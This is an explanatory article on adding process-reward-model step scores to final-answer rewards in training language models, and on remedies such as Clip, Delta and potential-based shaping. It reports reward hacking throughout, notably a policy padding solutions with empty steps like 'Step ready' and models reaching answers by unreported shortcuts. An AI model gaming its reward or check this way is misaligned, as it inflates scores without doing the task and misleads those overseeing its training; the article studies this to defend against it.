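# Adding step-by-step rewards to final-answer rewards, and how language models game the step scores

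## Why right answers can reward wrong steps, and how step rewards are added

In reinforcement learning, a system makes an attempt, a reward measures how good the attempt was, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-reward attempts more likely. Developers of large language models use this method to improve reasoning in mathematics, science and programming, because many problems in those fields have answers that a program can check. The model being trained (the policy) writes a solution in steps and ends with an answer. If the answer is right, the solution earns a single reward, the outcome reward, also called a success reward or a verifiable reward.

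The check is usually simple. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on errors in such checks, describes extracting the final answer, putting it into a standard form, and testing whether it is equivalent to a stored reference. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note that rules like these give clear pass-or-fail verdicts without costly human judgement. They add that the verdict arrives only at the end of the solution and carries too little information to correct the steps that led to it.

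A program that checks only the final answer gives full reward to any solution that ends in the right answer, even if some of its steps are wrong. One remedy is to add a second reward from a process reward model (PRM), a learned model that scores each step of a solution. But policies in training have learned to exploit the step scores, for instance by padding their solutions with trivially correct steps. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that the measured reward goes up while performance on the intended task does not. Some developers, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, have dropped PRMs.

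### A right answer from two wrong steps

Take a short problem. A shop sells pens in boxes of 12. Mara buys 4 boxes and gives away 15 pens. How many pens does she have left? The answer is 33. Suppose the policy writes:

1. Multiply the boxes by the pens in each box, then subtract the pens that Mara gave away.
2. 4 × 12 = 46.
3. 46 − 15 = 33, so Mara has 33 pens left.

The plan in step 1 is sound. Step 2 is wrong because 4 × 12 is 48, not 46, and step 3 is wrong because 46 − 15 is 31, not 33. The first error makes the count two pens too low and the second makes it two too high, so they cancel and the solution passes the check with the correct answer, 33. This is a flawed positive, meaning a solution with a correct final answer and at least one wrong or unsupported step.

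Training uses the outcome reward to compute an advantage for each step. A positive advantage makes the step more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. The advantage is the step's return, which is the total reward from that step onward, minus a baseline, which is the return expected on this problem. Here the only reward is the 1 at the end, so all three steps have a return of 1. If the policy writes eight solutions and four pass, the average return of 0.5 can serve as the baseline. Every step then has an advantage of 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, so training reinforces the two wrong steps exactly as much as the sound one.

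Credit assignment is the rule that decides how much of a reward each step receives, and giving every step the same amount is about the crudest such rule. The two most common algorithms differ in where the baseline comes from. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) learns it, while GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) takes it from a group of solutions to the same problem, as in the example. GRPO commonly also divides the advantage by the spread of rewards in the group, which changes its size but not its sign. The scale of the reward also matters little. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) gives a right answer +1 and anything else −1, which shifts the baseline, but the flawed positive still scores above it.

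Training on final answers tends to remove errors that usually spoil the answer, but it can strengthen errors that cancel earlier ones. Suppose that three of the four solutions that pass have no errors and the fourth is the solution above, while the four that fail all write 4 × 12 = 46 and then subtract correctly to get 31. The false product appears in five solutions. It receives +0.5 once and −0.5 four times, for a total of −1.5, so training discourages it. But after the line with 46, the false result 33 receives +0.5 once and the true result 31 receives −0.5 four times, so training favors the wrong subtraction.

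Rewarding wrong steps matters more over a long training run if the errors repeat. *Checking the Checkers* distinguishes between random and systematic mistakes by the check, since a policy can learn to trigger only the systematic kind. Two slips that happen to cancel are close to random, but a habit of guessing an answer and testing it against the numbers in the problem is closer to systematic, because it can succeed repeatedly.

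There is little direct evidence that such habits grow in training, and one careful experiment suggests otherwise. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes training small code models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) against a test suite that passes some wrong programs. The amount of reward going to wrong programs stayed flat over 400 training steps in five repeated runs. This result covers only code, small models and short training.

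### Flawed positives in current models

Solutions with right answers often contain wrong steps. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) evaluated each step separately in 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. Of the 1,928 steps in solutions with right answers, 350 (18.2%) were wrong, and an outcome reward would have encouraged all of them. The opposite problem was larger. In solutions with wrong answers, 49.9% of the steps were correct, and an outcome reward would have penalised them.

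The broadest recent evidence on strong models is *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, August 2026), which audited 3,528 solutions by eleven models to competition and research-level problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. It looked for "solution hacking", in which a model reaches the correct answer through a shortcut (numerical search, enumeration, extrapolation from a few cases, a guessed formula or a guessed answer) at the point where the problem is meant to test a derivation. The share of correct answers that relied on such shortcuts was highest for GPT-4.1, an older model included as a weak reference, at 44.1%, and lowest for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, at 8.2%. It was 21.0% for GPT-5.5 and 23.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. Across all solutions, right or wrong, the rate rose with difficulty, from 2.2% on textbook problems to 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's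 Last Exam, a collection of research-level questions.

These figures come from a panel of three language models that voted on each solution, with no model voting on its own work. To test the panel, the researchers had experts with doctorates label 300 solutions. The panel agreed with the experts 75.4% of the time, missed 39% of the shortcuts they confirmed, and flagged 17% of the solutions they considered clean. Ren and colleagues therefore present their rates as lower bounds. That is correct for the sample they tested, but a panel with these error rates would understate the true rate only if it were above roughly 30%, and would overstate a lower one. The false-alarm rate is probably lower on ordinary solutions, because the researchers deliberately included many suspicious solutions in the sample and the panel flagged very little on easy problems. Even so, it is safer to treat the rates as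 lower bounds for the weak models in the audit than for the strong ones.

Shortcuts in this sense also overlap only partly with flawed positives, since every step of a shortcut can be correct. One model, asked for the longest tour through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle, stated a formula as known, tried it on 4, 6 and 8 points, and substituted, so its answer rests on an unsupported step. Another model had to find six consecutive primes with a given product. It took the sixth root, searched the odd numbers nearby and multiplied until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack, yet every step is true, and the match proves the answer because a number has only one prime factorisation. They stress this difference themselves. When they ran a conventional step checker on solutions with right answers, it passed 14.7% of the shortcuts and found local errors in 53.0% of the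 solutions without shortcuts. A scorer that checks only whether each step is correct will therefore miss some shortcuts.

Ren and colleagues conjecture that training on final answers caused the behaviour, but they explicitly do not claim causality and ran no training experiment to test it. They reason that under an outcome reward, guessing and checking always beats giving up, and the reward does not distinguish a derived answer from one found by searching. Their comparison of successive model versions is hard to read as support, since shortcuts became rarer from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 (49.5% to 37.0% on a common set of problems) and from Gemini 2.5 to 3.1 Pro (20.7% to 13.4%). In the Claude Opus line, they fell to 20.4% with version 4.7 and rose again to 35.2% with 4.8.

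### Where step scores come from

A process reward model takes in the problem and the solution so far and returns a number for the latest step, the step score. On the pens problem a good one would give step 1 a high score and steps 2 and 3 low ones. It learns to do so from example steps with labels attached, and the labels come mainly from people, from sampled continuations, or from another language model. (Formal tools are a newer option. *LeanPRM* (2026) lists one method that takes its labels from the proof programs Z3 and Isabelle, though that method does not reach open-ended proofs.)

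The best-known human step labels are in OpenAI's PRM800K dataset. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) built it for *Let's Verify Step by Step* by having people mark about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. To qualify, each labeller had to agree with the researchers' marks at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and easy to verify and moved the solution forward, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative otherwise. They stopped labelling a solution at the first negative step.

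When Lightman and colleagues turned this dataset's labels into scores, they counted neutral steps as positive because this worked slightly better for choosing among finished solutions (78.2% correct against 77.4%). This matters for reinforcement learning because a scorer built this way treats an idle step much like a useful one. It also matters that in an early phase of the labelling, when people built solutions one step at a time, they sometimes got stuck in "endless sequences of neutral steps". Some later labelling schemes keep the categories separate. The rubric in *VersaPRM* (2025), for example, has its own grade, "OK", for steps that are correct but redundant.

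Also, only 14.2% of the solutions in PRM800K reach the correct final answer. The researchers deliberately chose wrong solutions that looked convincing, which improved the scorer more per label. The data therefore contain comparatively few solutions with correct final answers, which are the ones where flawed positives occur.

Human marking is also expensive. *ScalePRM* (2025) stresses this, noting that 800,000 labels covered only 12,000 problems. The common substitute, Monte Carlo estimation, needs a known answer but no labellers. A language model writes several continuations from each step to the end, and a program counts how many reach the right answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used eight continuations per step in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They labelled a step correct if any of the eight succeeded (a hard label) or recorded the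 fraction that succeeded (a soft label).

The hard label can mark a wrong step as correct, as the pens problem shows. Suppose a model continues eight times from "4 × 12 = 46". Seven continuations subtract 15 and get 31. The eighth corrects 46 to 48 and gets the right answer, 33. The hard label requires only one success, so "4 × 12 = 46" is labeled "correct".

If a continuation reaches the right answer with probability p, the hard label will be "correct" with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸. For p = 0.1 that is 57%. A wrong step from which the model recovers one time in ten will therefore be labeled correct 57% of the time, while a right step in a hard problem that the model finishes one time in ten will be labeled wrong 43% of the time. As Zhang and colleagues put it, such labels train a value model, which predicts the chance of future success, when the aim was to judge whether the current step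 is correct. They tried stricter thresholds, up to seven successes in eight, and results got worse on both of their tests. A stricter threshold catches more of the recovered errors, but it presumably also labels more correct steps on hard problems as wrong.

The third source is a language model that reads each step and judges it directly. This avoids confusing a step's correctness with future success, but the judge makes its own mistakes, which vary with the kind of step. *PRO-Step* (2026), which studies models that answer questions by searching documents, reports 84% agreement between a model's step labels and the research team's on 50 examples. A stronger model then audited the labels. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.82 for answer steps but only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning steps. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of that audit and the task was not mathematics,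 so the low figure is a reason for caution but not a reliable estimate for mathematical reasoning. *ScalePRM* tries to reduce such mistakes by pooling several independent verdicts on each step.

Zhang and colleagues compared the sources by training a scorer on each and testing every scorer in two ways. In the first test, a benchmark called ProcessBench, the scorer had to find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there was none. The ProcessBench F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on error-free ones. In the second test, the scorer picked the best of eight finished solutions and was graded only on whether the final answer was correct.

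| Source of the step labels | Training examples | Locating the first wrong step (average F1) | Picking the best of eight (average % correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling (existing Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Sampling (new data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Judgement by a language model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human marking (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The scorer trained on human labels was the best at detecting wrong steps, and it used the fewest examples. On the second test, the scorer trained on the new sampled labels came first, although plain majority voting over the eight answers, at 66.2%, beat every scorer in the table. The ranking reversed because a test that checks only final answers does not penalise a scorer for giving high scores to solutions that reach the right answer through wrong steps. People who checked right-answer solutions from a 7-billion-parameter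 model for the team found wrong steps in a substantial share, and more of them on harder problems.

ProcessBench contains 521 solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step, the cases that matter most for training. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, a widely used scorer trained on sampled labels, located the error in 13.9% of these cases, averaged over four sets of problems, and a scorer trained on PRM800K located it in 38.2%. Zhang and colleagues then kept only the training solutions on which sampling and a judging model agreed about where the error was, about 40% of the data. The scorer they trained on the filtered data located the error in 53.9% of cases, and a version ten times larger did so in 58.1%. They also found that four of the open scorers gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, which suggests that those scorers had partly learned to predict whether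 the answer was right.

These results date from January 2025, when stronger judges already existed. OpenAI's o1-mini, prompted to find the errors directly, scored 87.9 on ProcessBench, against 78.3 for the best scorer from Zhang and colleagues. Scorers and labels may have improved since, but a policy trained with the scorers of that period would have found many wrong steps that they rated as correct.

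### Adding the scores to the reward

The basic way to combine the two kinds of reward is to add them. For a solution of n steps, training tries to maximise the average of

R + α × (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) − β × D

where R is the outcome reward (1 or 0), s₁ to sₙ are the step scores, and α is the weight on them. D measures how far the policy has drifted from the model it started as, usually by a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to the same text. The factor β sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there because a learned scorer is most reliable on text similar to its training data, and a policy that moves far enough away may come upon text that the scorer overrates. With α at zero, the formula reduces to training on final answers.

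The pens problem shows how the sum changes the advantages. This example ignores the drift penalty and assumes a good scorer, which gives 0.9 to every sound step and 0.1 to a step that is wrong or rests on an earlier mistake. The flawed positive has scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, so its returns from steps 1, 2 and 3 are 1 + 1.1α, 1 + 0.2α and 1 + 0.1α. The baseline is the average return at the same position over the same eight solutions as before: three clean, one flawed positive and four that end in 31. Subtracting it gives the flawed positive an advantage of 0.5 − 0.6α for steps 1 and 2, and 0.5 − 0.3α for step 3.

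| Weight α | Step 1 (sound plan) | Step 2 (4 × 12 = 46) | Step 3 (46 − 15 = 33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| 0.5 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.35 |
| 1 | −0.10 | −0.10 | +0.20 |
| 2 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.10 |

With a modest weight, all three steps remain encouraged, only less than before. The false product loses its encouragement once α passes about 0.83, and the false subtraction once it passes about 1.67. So even an accurate scorer changes the direction of training only if its scores weigh enough against the outcome reward. By that point the sound plan in step 1 has a negative advantage as well, because its return includes the scores of everything that follows. (The clean solutions open with the same plan and have positive advantages there, so across the group the pushes on it cancel out.)

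A large weight on the step scores encourages padding. With α at 1, a clean three-step solution earns 2.7 from step scores and 1 from the right answer, and one more harmless step could add as much as 0.9. This happens because adding positive scores favors long solutions. When Lightman and colleagues ranked finished solutions, they multiplied the step scores instead, which they noted puts long solutions at a slight disadvantage.

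Mixtures have varied widely. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) includes a test of 0.9 process reward mixed with 0.1 outcome reward on a model with half a billion parameters. Models trained in that study on process reward alone often produced contradictions. The researchers attributed these to longer chains of reasoning, in which each part looked plausible but the whole was inconsistent. In the study of flawed thinking cited above, the researchers first used a language model as a judge to give partial rewards for preliminary steps. They dropped the judge after that run reached 31% accuracy, compared with 34% for final-answer reward alone. A three-point gap between two single runs is weak evidence about step rewards in general.

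### The early evidence for step feedback

The idea looked promising largely because of a comparison by DeepMind. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with feedback on either the steps or the final answer. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained at least one wrong step (a flawed positive). For the second measure, people checked the steps of 200 such solutions from each model.

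In one of their flawed positives, the problem is to find how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly computed six masks a day, but then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day". It still multiplied by two and gave the correct answer, 12.

Their reinforcement learning method was expert iteration, a simple loop in which the policy writes many solutions, a selection rule keeps the good ones, and the policy trains to imitate those. The final-answer version used an automatic check to keep solutions with correct final answers. Other versions selected solutions with either a process reward model or an outcome reward model, which predicts whether the final answer will be right instead of checking it. The process reward model was trained on 9,856 step labels from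 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake. At test time, each policy wrote 96 solutions per problem, and a vote or a learned model chose among them.

| Training of the policy | Choice among 96 solutions | Right answers with a wrong step | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer reinforcement learning | Majority vote | 19.8% | 23.5% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 11.4% | 22.3% |
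| Final-answer reinforcement learning | Outcome reward model | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 5.5% | 13.8% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with a process reward model | Process reward model | 3.8% | 12.9% |

In the first two rows, the two policies gave wrong answers about equally often, but the one trained on final answers reached its right answers through wrong steps far more often. The measurement is noisy, however. That policy's 19.8% rate is an average over raters; it falls to 7.9% if both raters must agree that a step is wrong and rises to 31.7% if one is enough. For the imitation policy, the range is 4.8% to 18.0%, so the two ranges overlap. When Uesato and colleagues started from the imitation model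 and added training on final answers, the share of right answers with wrong steps rose only from 11.4% to 12.1%, which was not statistically significant.

The last two rows are less favourable to process reward models than later citations of this work might suggest. An outcome reward model trained without human step labels did just as well. Uesato and colleagues looked into why and found that its predictions after each step matched the human step labels more often (85%) than the correctness of the final answer (77%). Recognising a wrong step was apparently easier for the model than working out the answer. They warned that this might be peculiar to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. On their evidence, low rates of flawed positives required feedback on steps or something that imitates it, and a dedicated process reward model was one way to achieve them.

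This early result comes from an old model and problems that are now easy, and it did not test the sum of rewards given above. The process reward model chose the best of 96 candidates at each step, up to a limit of 15 steps, and the training treated each step as a separate episode, so no policy received a total of step scores that it could raise by writing more.

Lightman and colleagues then found the strongest evidence for the idea, using harder problems and far more labels. Their process reward model, built from GPT-4, picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 competition-style problems when choosing among 1,860 attempts at each. On questions from recent school and competition exams it reached 72.9%, against 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting. They attributed the advantage to easier credit assignment, since a step label shows where a solution went wrong, and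 argued that rewarding the reasoning directly is also safer than relying on outcomes. The model that wrote the solutions stayed fixed in these tests. Lightman and colleagues called training it by reinforcement learning against the reward model a natural next step, but deliberately left that out of their study.

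## The experiment in which a model padded its solutions

Training a policy against a step scorer is a harder test of the scorer than ranking finished solutions, because training reinforces whatever earns a high score, whether or not it deserves one. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used mathematics problems to test whether a learned reward model adds anything in training when a program can already check the final answer. Training with raw step scores caused the policy to collapse. The paper proposed two repairs, Clip and Delta, which prevented the collapse and brought small gains over the outcome reward alone.

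### Set-up and first results

Gao and colleagues used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model from Alibaba, and tested it on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. For training, they used only the questions and reference answers from another collection, MathInstruct.

The process reward model started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as the policy. To make its training data, a larger model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, wrote 16 solutions to each question, and the researchers kept the questions that had both right and wrong solutions. The larger model then gave each step a hard label, which marked the step as correct if at least one of eight continuations from it reached the right answer.

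The step scores had a weight of 1, the reward for a right answer was 5, and the drift penalty had a factor of 0.1. If the reward for a right answer is 1, as in the formula given earlier, the equivalent step-score weight α is 0.2. Each batch had 1,024 questions with eight solutions each, and full training ran for five epochs, or passes through the questions.

Gao and colleagues measured accuracy with both greedy decoding and sampling. In greedy decoding, the model always picks the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), so it gives one fixed solution per problem. In sampling, it draws each token at random according to its probability, as it does when it writes solutions in training. The accuracy figures below are for greedy decoding unless otherwise noted.

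The untrained policy solved 24.90% of the test problems, and training on the outcome reward alone raised this to 30.58%. When the researchers added an outcome reward model, accuracy was 30.57%. They suggest that its prediction adds little when a program already checks the answer. When they added raw step scores instead, accuracy fell to 11.16% after one epoch, less than half that of the untrained policy. They reported the first-epoch figure because performance got significantly worse in later epochs.

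### What the policy learned to write

During the run with raw step scores, solutions became much longer and the number of steps rose sharply. When asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, the trained policy began with five steps that were only headings: "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers", "Establish formula", "Plug numbers into formula" and "Solve". The process reward model scored them 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93. Later steps were as short as "Step ready", "Step nothing" and a single emoji, and scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The return for the whole solution was 146.42. Since each step can score at most 1 and a correct answer adds 5, the solution must have had roughly 140 steps or more.

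The scorer is wrong to give the opening steps high scores, and the way it got its labels may explain the mistake. "Understand pattern" contains no error, and a model that continues from it is about as likely to succeed as one that starts from the bare problem. If the model can solve the problem, at least one of eight continuations will probably succeed, so the empty step gets the label "correct". Human labels can have the same weakness if neutral steps count as positive, as they did for Lightman and colleagues.

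The closing steps correctly received low scores, but those scores were still above zero, so each one added to the total reward. A more accurate scorer would have given "Understand pattern" a lower score, but the policy would still have gained by repeating "Step ready" as long as that step scored above zero.

### Why padding paid

Six padding steps that score 0.95 each earn 5.7, more than the 5 for a right answer. Even steps that score only 0.12 each, as "Step ready" does, earn 5.04 if there are 42 of them. A wrong solution with enough padding therefore earns more than a short, correct one.

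Padding also raises the reward more than learning mathematics does. In the run with the outcome reward alone, accuracy under sampling rose from 16.79% to 27.05%. At a reward of 5 per right answer, that improvement adds about 0.51 to the average reward per solution. One extra step with a score of 0.95 adds nearly twice as much, and the policy can write one on any problem, including those it cannot solve. Because a step's return includes all later rewards, padding at the end of a solution also raises the return of every step before it. Training then reinforces the whole solution, including any mistakes in it.

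The drift penalty was too weak to prevent this. With a factor of 0.1, it cancels a step score of 0.95 only if the policy has become about 13,000 times more likely than the starting model to write that step (ln 13,000 ≈ 9.5). Once a solution has become repetitive, the starting model is probably also more likely to continue the repetition, which would reduce the penalty further.

Gao and colleagues confirmed the cause by padding a solution themselves. In the problem, Tom has 220 baseball cards, wants to keep at least half, and will share the rest equally among five brothers. They made three altered versions of a solution with the correct answer, 110. One added empty steps such as "Step done" and "Step end", one repeated a middle step, and one repeated the last sentence. They then compared each version's return with that of the original. With raw step scores, the empty steps and the repeated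 middle step both raised the return a lot. No policy had adapted to the scorer in this test, so the weakness existed before training.

Researchers were still summing raw scores a year later. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) describes training Google's Gemma-3-12B with a reward for the right answer plus a process reward, which is the sum of the scorer's probabilities over all steps.

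### Penalties, averages and standardised scores

A length penalty is an obvious remedy, but it does not remove the incentive to pad. Gao and colleagues describe subtracting a constant amount for each step, though the formula in their appendix multiplies that amount by the step's number. If the penalty is constant, it must be at least 0.95 to stop a padding step with a score of 0.95 from raising the total reward, and a useful step with a score of 0.8 would then lower the total by 0.15. If the penalty starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.1 per step, padding still raises the total through the ninth step. In the artificial test, the length penalty favoured the padded solution in all three versions once there were enough repetitions.

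A length penalty can also cause the opposite problem, in which the model writes too few steps. *ExpRL* (2026) gave process rewards to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, dividing its solutions into steps at the headings the model writes by default, and also penalised long solutions. After training, many solutions had only one heading or none, which left hardly any steps to score. The number of steps stayed much more varied in a run without the length penalty, but that run also used a different version of the model. The paper attributes the loss of steps mainly to the combination of process rewards and the length penalty.

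Length normalisation divides each step score by the number of steps, which turns the sum into an average. This caps their total contribution to the reward at 1, well below the reward of 5 for a right answer. Padding can still raise the average. Four steps with scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 average 0.775, and adding six steps with scores of 0.95 raises the average to 0.88, partly because the weak second step now counts for a tenth of the average instead of a quarter. In the artificial test, length normalisation favoured the padded solution only when the last sentence was repeated often enough.

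One of the rewards in *ScalePRM* has a similar weakness. It is 0.4 times the share of steps that the scorer marks correct, plus 0.6 times the scorer's verdict on the whole solution. A four-step solution with two correct steps gets 0.2 from the first part, and adding six trivially correct steps raises that to 0.32. Because the first part cannot exceed 0.4, padding raises the reward far less than it would under a raw sum, but a model can still gain by diluting its errors. Gao and colleagues report no training runs with length normalisation or a length penalty, so their evidence against both comes only from the artificial solutions.

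Gao and colleagues did train with standardised scores, a method DeepSeek had used (covered in the next section). Standardising subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. Accuracy was 29.66% after the second epoch, dropped sharply from the third, and was 12.36% after the fifth. They call the training unstable but don't work out why. The reason may be that standardising makes an average step worth nothing, but a model can still accumulate reward from above-average steps. If the average score is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.1, a padding step with a score of 0.95 gets a reward of +1.5, and four such steps add up to more than the reward for a right answer.

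Developers can also remove the step scores before the policy learns to exploit them. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes training a video-editing agent with a fixed weight on process rewards. After the 30th update, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. Late in training, the agent went on calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. In a later run, the researchers reduced the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30, and they report that this mitigated the problem. They chose this schedule after seeing where the first run went wrong, which a developer with a new task would not know in advance.

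### Clip and Delta

Clip puts a ceiling of zero on what any step can earn. For a threshold η, it pays each step

min(score − η, 0)

A step that scores above the threshold gets a reward of 0, and a step that scores below it gets a penalty equal to the shortfall. With a threshold of 0.7, a padding step that scores 0.95 gets 0, and "Step ready", which scores 0.12, gets −0.58. The step rewards can never add up to more than zero, however long the solution is.

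Delta keeps positive rewards but subtracts the next step's score from each step's own. If a solution has K steps with scores s₁ to s_K, Delta pays

- sₖ − sₖ₊₁ for each step before the last two,
- sₖ for the last step but one,
- 0 for the final step, where the outcome reward already provides guidance.

If the first three steps of a four-step solution score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, Delta gives the first step a reward of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, the second 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, the third 0.8 and the last 0. A step's return is the sum of its own reward and all later rewards, so the first step's return is 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.8 = 0.9, the second's is −0.3 + 0.8 = 0.5, the third's is 0.8 and the last's is 0. Each step before the last has a return equal to its own score because every later step's score is added once and subtracted once.

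The table compares the methods on this solution, assuming a score of 0.9 for the final step and a threshold of 0.7 for Clip. It leaves out the outcome reward, which adds 5 to every return if the answer is right.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Final step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step score | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Return with raw scores | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Payment under Clip | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
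| Return under Clip | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Payment under Delta | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Return under Delta | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Return under Clip, then Delta | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |

With raw scores, the weak second step has a higher return than the better third step only because more steps follow it. Under Delta, the returns are in the same order as the scores, except for the final step.

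Clip stops padding from raising the reward, but it makes writing fewer steps safer, because each additional step can be penalized but never rewarded. A policy could avoid penalties by merging several operations into one step or by leaving out a difficult step that the scorer might mark down. At the weights used here, this pressure is mild. If one step in ten falls 0.3 below the threshold, the total penalty for ten steps averages 0.3, compared with a reward of 5 for a right answer. Clip also counts later steps' penalties against sound earlier steps, as the first step in the table shows, and it ignores all differences between scores above the threshold.

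Delta stops scores from accumulating. Adding ten more padding steps after the first step leaves the first step's return at 0.9 and doesn't change the solution's total. But each padding step still has a return equal to its own high score. Suppose the policy can write either a useful step that would score 0.6 or a padding step that would score 0.95. If both lead to the right answer equally often, the padding step's expected return under Delta is 0.35 higher. The useful step has the higher expected return only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 7 percentage points, since 0.07 × 5 = 0.35.

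The rule for the final step also gives the policy an incentive to delay its answer. If the policy states the right answer immediately, that final step has a return of 5. If it first writes a padding step with a score of 0.95, the padding step has a return of 5.95. The artificial test could not reveal this because it compared the returns of whole solutions, and under Delta those returns depend only on the first step's score and the final answer.

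Applying Clip first and then Delta removes this bonus. A padding step above the threshold has the same return as ending the solution, and only the weak step has a lower return, as the last row of the table shows. Gao and colleagues got their best greedy accuracy from this combination and tested it on other models. However, it still doesn't penalize padding that scores above the threshold, so training can still favor padding over a hard step that might score below it.

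A later method, *Cliff* (2026), can give a wrong solution partial credit for the part before its first mistake. To rule out gaming by padding, its appendix sets two general requirements: a right solution must always earn more in total than a wrong one, and a wrong solution must not earn more by lengthening its valid part. With typical values from the experiments, partial credit below 30% of full credit was enough to meet the first requirement. The second required a very small value, and the main experiments used no partial credit. *Cliff* also notes that a longer valid part is a problem only if the addition is padding. Reasoning that advances the solution deserves a reward, and only the judgement of the steps can distinguish it from padding.

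### The older idea behind Delta

Researchers in reinforcement learning met the same problem long before language models. Adding rewards that guide a learner toward its goal is called shaping. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) trace its use through the 1990s, when it helped train a robot to press keys, groups of robots to forage and an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. In the bicycle work, Randløv and Alstrøm found that an agent rewarded for progress toward the goal could learn to ride in a loop and collect the reward forever. Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar risk for a robot footballer rewarded for reaching the ball, since the rewards for touching it can add up to more than the reward for scoring. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes more generally that in tasks that end, a bonus for every step can favour longer attempts or a delayed ending.

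Ng, Harada and Russell worked out which additions are safe in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Their method, potential-based shaping, gives every state a number called its potential, Φ, which can express how promising the state is. For a move from state s to state s′, the learner receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount, a factor that makes later rewards count for less. As Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains, no cycle through a sequence of states yields a net benefit from these rewards. With γ at 1, a bicycle that returns to where it started has gained and lost the same potential. Under standard conditions, any policy that is optimal with the extra rewards is also optimal without them. Ng and colleagues also proved that rewards of any other form may make a worse policy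 optimal unless one assumes more about the task.

To apply this to a written solution, the potential after each step can be that step's score, and the potential of the bare problem can be 0. The potential must also be 0 at the end. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) attributes this requirement for tasks of finite length to work by Grześ. With γ at 1 and the scores from the table, the shaping rewards are 0.9, −0.4, 0.3 and −0.8, which sum to 0. The returns from each step onward are 0, −0.9, −0.5 and −0.8. Each is the negative of the potential before that step.

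Shaping leaves the best choice unchanged because, when the policy is about to write the second step, it lowers the return of every possible second step by the same 0.9. *TACO* (2026), which applies the idea to models that use tools, shows that in general shaping lowers the value of each action by the potential of the current state, which doesn't depend on the action.

Delta uses the same differences with the sign reversed. Shaping rewards a step with the new score minus the old one, so the drop from 0.9 to 0.5 gives the second step a reward of -0.4. Delta uses the current score minus the next one, so the same drop gives the first step a reward of 0.4. In both cases the intermediate scores cancel in the sum, which keeps the total bounded. But under Delta a step's return rises with its own score, which differs between possible steps. Delta therefore changes which step training favours, and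 the guarantee of Ng and colleagues does not cover it. This is partly intended, because exact shaping can change how fast a policy learns but not which policy is best. Delta's scores can steer the policy toward better steps or toward steps that merely score well.

Delta is also unusual because the reward for one step depends on the next step's score. In the example, the second step's score of 0.5 lowers the first step's reward by 0.5. Gao and colleagues are right that the total reward for a solution is bounded, since it depends only on the first step's score and the final answer. But a step's return includes only rewards from that step onward, so training never counts the 0.5 deduction against the second step. As a result, training still pushes up the score of every step before the last.

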